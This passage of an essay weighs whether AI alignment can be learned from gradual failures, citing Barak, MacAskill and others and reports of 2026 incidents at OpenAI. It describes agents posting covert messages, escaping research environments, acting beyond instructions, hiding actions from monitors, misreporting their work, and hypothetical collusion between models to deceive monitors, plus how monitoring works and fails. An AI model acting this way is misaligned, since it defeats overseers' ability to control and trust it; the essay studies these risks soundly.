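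MacAskill quotes Christiano as agreeing that developers must get alignment right on the first "critical" try, but disagreeing that they can learn nothing from earlier failures. Similarly, a surgical student's first real operation differs from every practice session, but practice still helps a great deal.

Some critics object that no other kind of safety has to be complete. One commenter in the discussion of *What the discontinuity is* points out that nobody talks of "solving" car safety, which has improved little by little. But that happened because engineers could study crashes afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, a page of their online supplement, that an AI system could in principle have some tolerance for error, but that a system which behaves well 95 percent of the time needn't produce a future that is 95 percent good.

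### Is there a first one?

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, doubts that the line between Before and After exists. In the discussion under *A non-review*, he replies that there will be many generations of Bobs, not just one, and that people will give each a little more responsibility than the last. A Bob might start as an intern and go on to manage a team, then run a town, then a province. To surprise everyone at the end, all of them would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes in everything else.

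Barak also thinks the term "takeover" combines several things. Hacking and designing biological weapons, for example, are separate abilities, and AI systems will probably reach dangerous levels in them at different times. He sees a long series of systems that could do more and more damage, with no particular one being the first that could take over.

Much of this is plausible, but as with the heap of wheat, some models may be able to take over even if there is no exact first one. Barak accepts that AI systems could cause an extinction if they were deeply built into the world's infrastructure and all turned malicious at once. His better point is that neighbouring models should behave similarly, so developers should see misaligned tendencies growing long before they become fatal.

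Barak says a model could escape notice only if it cared solely about takeover and was content to leave it to a later model. Otherwise it would act too early, and people would catch it. A commenter asks him to suppose that misaligned systems do see one another as allies. They could then wait without giving up on takeover, and the early warnings might never come. Barak agrees that researchers should look for such loyalty between models.

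Each early warning can also carry some risk of takeover. Suppose a misaligned model has a 1 percent chance of succeeding if it tries to take over, so it normally doesn't try. In one run out of every 100,000, it badly overestimates its chances and makes an attempt. A million runs will produce about ten attempts. If developers catch the first one and stop, they have taken a risk of about 1 percent, but if they fix what they can and continue through all ten, the risk is nearly 10 percent. Barak may well be right that people would get many warnings, but the warnings help less if people ignore more of them.

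Lawfare's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says the book leaves questions open, including what happens before the first superhuman system. A commenter on *The problem*, another MIRI text, thinks that if people had three years to work with AI systems near human level, judging whether a takeover was likely would become much more complicated.

So gradual progress can help people correct mistakes, but only if failures show up while they are still small and later failures resemble them. Fixes also have to keep working on more capable models, and developers have to stop when the failures are serious. The events of 2026 provide some evidence on each of these conditions.

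### Noticing failures

There were plenty of small failures. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that by late October 2026, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. None of these incidents was anything like a catastrophe. This is roughly what Barak predicted, and it counts against the idea that misaligned systems will all behave perfectly until the end.

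People noticed some of the failures later than they should have. In a September letter, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI how it had missed nearly 20,000 covert messages that its agents posted on public websites over several weeks. The letter also repeats a remark that *Time* magazine attributed to an OpenAI employee, who said that the breach looked like a big warning shot to outsiders, but that inside the company "related incidents have been happening for a while". This evidence consists of a critic's questions and a second-hand quotation rather than the findings of an inquiry, but OpenAI has acknowledged that its monitoring didn't cover every training run or internal use in which models had tools.

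OpenAI has since built a larger monitoring system. Detectors check a model's internal activity at every token, the short pieces of text in which it reads and writes, and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. This adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed for whatever the system covers. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary and staff can't rule out a real problem in another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the work. Hundreds of agents working in parallel can do a lot in that hour, even though it is a quick response by human standards.

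OpenAI has relied most on reading what models write as they reason, but this tool is getting weaker. OpenAI trains models on the results of this reasoning but tries not to reward or punish the reasoning itself, so a model has no direct incentive to keep bad intentions out of it. Monitors can then read the reasoning for signs of trouble.

Pachocki wrote in September that OpenAI's ability to rely on this is "progressively diminishing", for three reasons:

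- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, so it is harder to leave the reasoning alone.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Models can do more without writing any reasoning down.

All three get worse as models improve. Pachocki hopes to make up for the loss by combining written reasoning with monitors that have direct access to a model's internal activity, but he expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress.

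Outside reviewers found other gaps. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, discovered a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions out of OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed every such flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the fixes.

### New failures and old ones

Developers can prepare for the next failure if it resembles the last one. In both the July and September incidents, an AI system reached the internet through a hole in OpenAI's research environment. Because of this important similarity, someone who had studied the July incident would not have been surprised by the September one.

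A change in behaviour earlier in the year would have been harder to predict. In July, OpenAI described a new model that could work towards a goal for a long time. When previous models hit a barrier in their test environment, they stopped and reported to the user. The new model often kept trying, and looked for ways to act outside the environment. A developer who had tested only the older models would have learned very little about how strong the barriers were, because those models hardly pushed against them.

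Greater persistence is useful in most jobs and may have developed gradually, but it still made a new kind of failure possible. Pachocki gives a related example from the Hugging Face breach. The agents followed their training not to manipulate people, but they broke other limits, and in doing so went against the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them. He says the fundamental challenge of alignment is generalisation, which is how a model applies its training to unfamiliar situations, and that researchers have no satisfactory theory of it.

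### Whether fixes last

Pachocki describes two main ways to train models to behave well, and a weakness in each. The first is to reward good behaviour while training a model to complete tasks. This works well on average but depends on whether the training covered the right situations. The second is to build on the good examples in the text the model first learned from. But if developers then push the model hard enough to achieve very difficult goals, it can learn to distort its decent-sounding reasoning to suit those goals.

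A fix can also appear to work better than it does. Suppose there are 100 kinds of misbehaviour, and a monitor can detect 90 of them. If developers train the model until the monitor finds nothing, the measured rate falls to zero, but the ten kinds the monitor can't detect remain. For this reason, a commenter in Barak's discussion worries that researchers who aim to drive failure rates to zero will mistake falling rates for progress.

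Mowshowitz thinks that at some level of ability, safety methods may stop working just as failures become much more dangerous, because the same ability causes both. For example, a model that learned to recognise and deceive its monitors would both weaken the safeguards and become more dangerous. Barak thinks it very unlikely that a technique would work one day and fail completely after one more training run. He expects methods to get visibly worse as models grow. But people would notice this only if they were measuring the right thing.

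The evidence from OpenAI's models is mixed. The company judged GPT-6 Astra to be much better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, so some of its methods carried over to a more capable model. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* that OpenAI then cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorisation or at telling users what kind of work it had done.

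GPT-6.1 may not have been worse than GPT-6, since OpenAI may have set a higher standard after the summer's incidents. But the improvement in Astra evidently didn't solve the problem for the next model in the family, even though very little time had passed.

### Stopping

A commenter on *What the discontinuity is* compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after cold rubber seals let hot gas escape. The commenter argues that a seal either holds or fails, so steady engineering progress can still end in a sudden disaster. The history also shows that people can fail to act on a warning. Engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights, and some advised against launching in the cold, but managers launched anyway.

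OpenAI did better in 2026. After the Hugging Face breach, it stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet, then restored the work piece by piece. It also paused one stage of training on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. OpenAI says its new security measures have caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

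The company paused training again in September, for 11 days. It announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites, and said it expected to have to "hit pause" again in future. A few days later it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. These three decisions in about three months are evidence that competition does not always prevent an AI company from stopping.

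The stops were short, though, and OpenAI itself decided when each would end. Whether they were long enough depends on what needed fixing. During the September pause, OpenAI patched software, tightened its networks and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and engineers can do much of that in 11 days. It would probably take much longer to learn why agents kept looking for ways out, or how to train that tendency away without merely hiding it. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, and days before Anthropic was due to list its shares.

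A longer stop would be harder for one company to justify. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor estimated that Chinese AI companies were at most six to twelve months behind American ones. A developer with a lead like that would keep most of it after a two-week pause, but may lose all of it to a less careful competitor if it pauses for a year. Pachocki also sees a safety reason to keep going, because people will need powerful, aligned AI to defend themselves against dangerous AI. He adds that this must not become an excuse for recklessness.

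Mowshowitz supports releasing models in steps for now, provided that developers use the steps partly to find out when to stop. He also distinguishes between letting people use a model on a company's own computers and publishing the model itself. If something goes wrong, a company can switch off a model it runs itself, but it can't recall copies that other people have downloaded.

Pachocki, whose company has relied on learning from each model, now thinks no AI developer has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until there are shared safety standards, and wants governments or outside auditors to enforce those standards. In the same month, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national safety requirements in the United States.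 President Trump said the country was not going to be "putting on brakes". Unless that position changes, each American developer will keep deciding for itself which failures are serious enough to stop for and when it has learned enough to resume.
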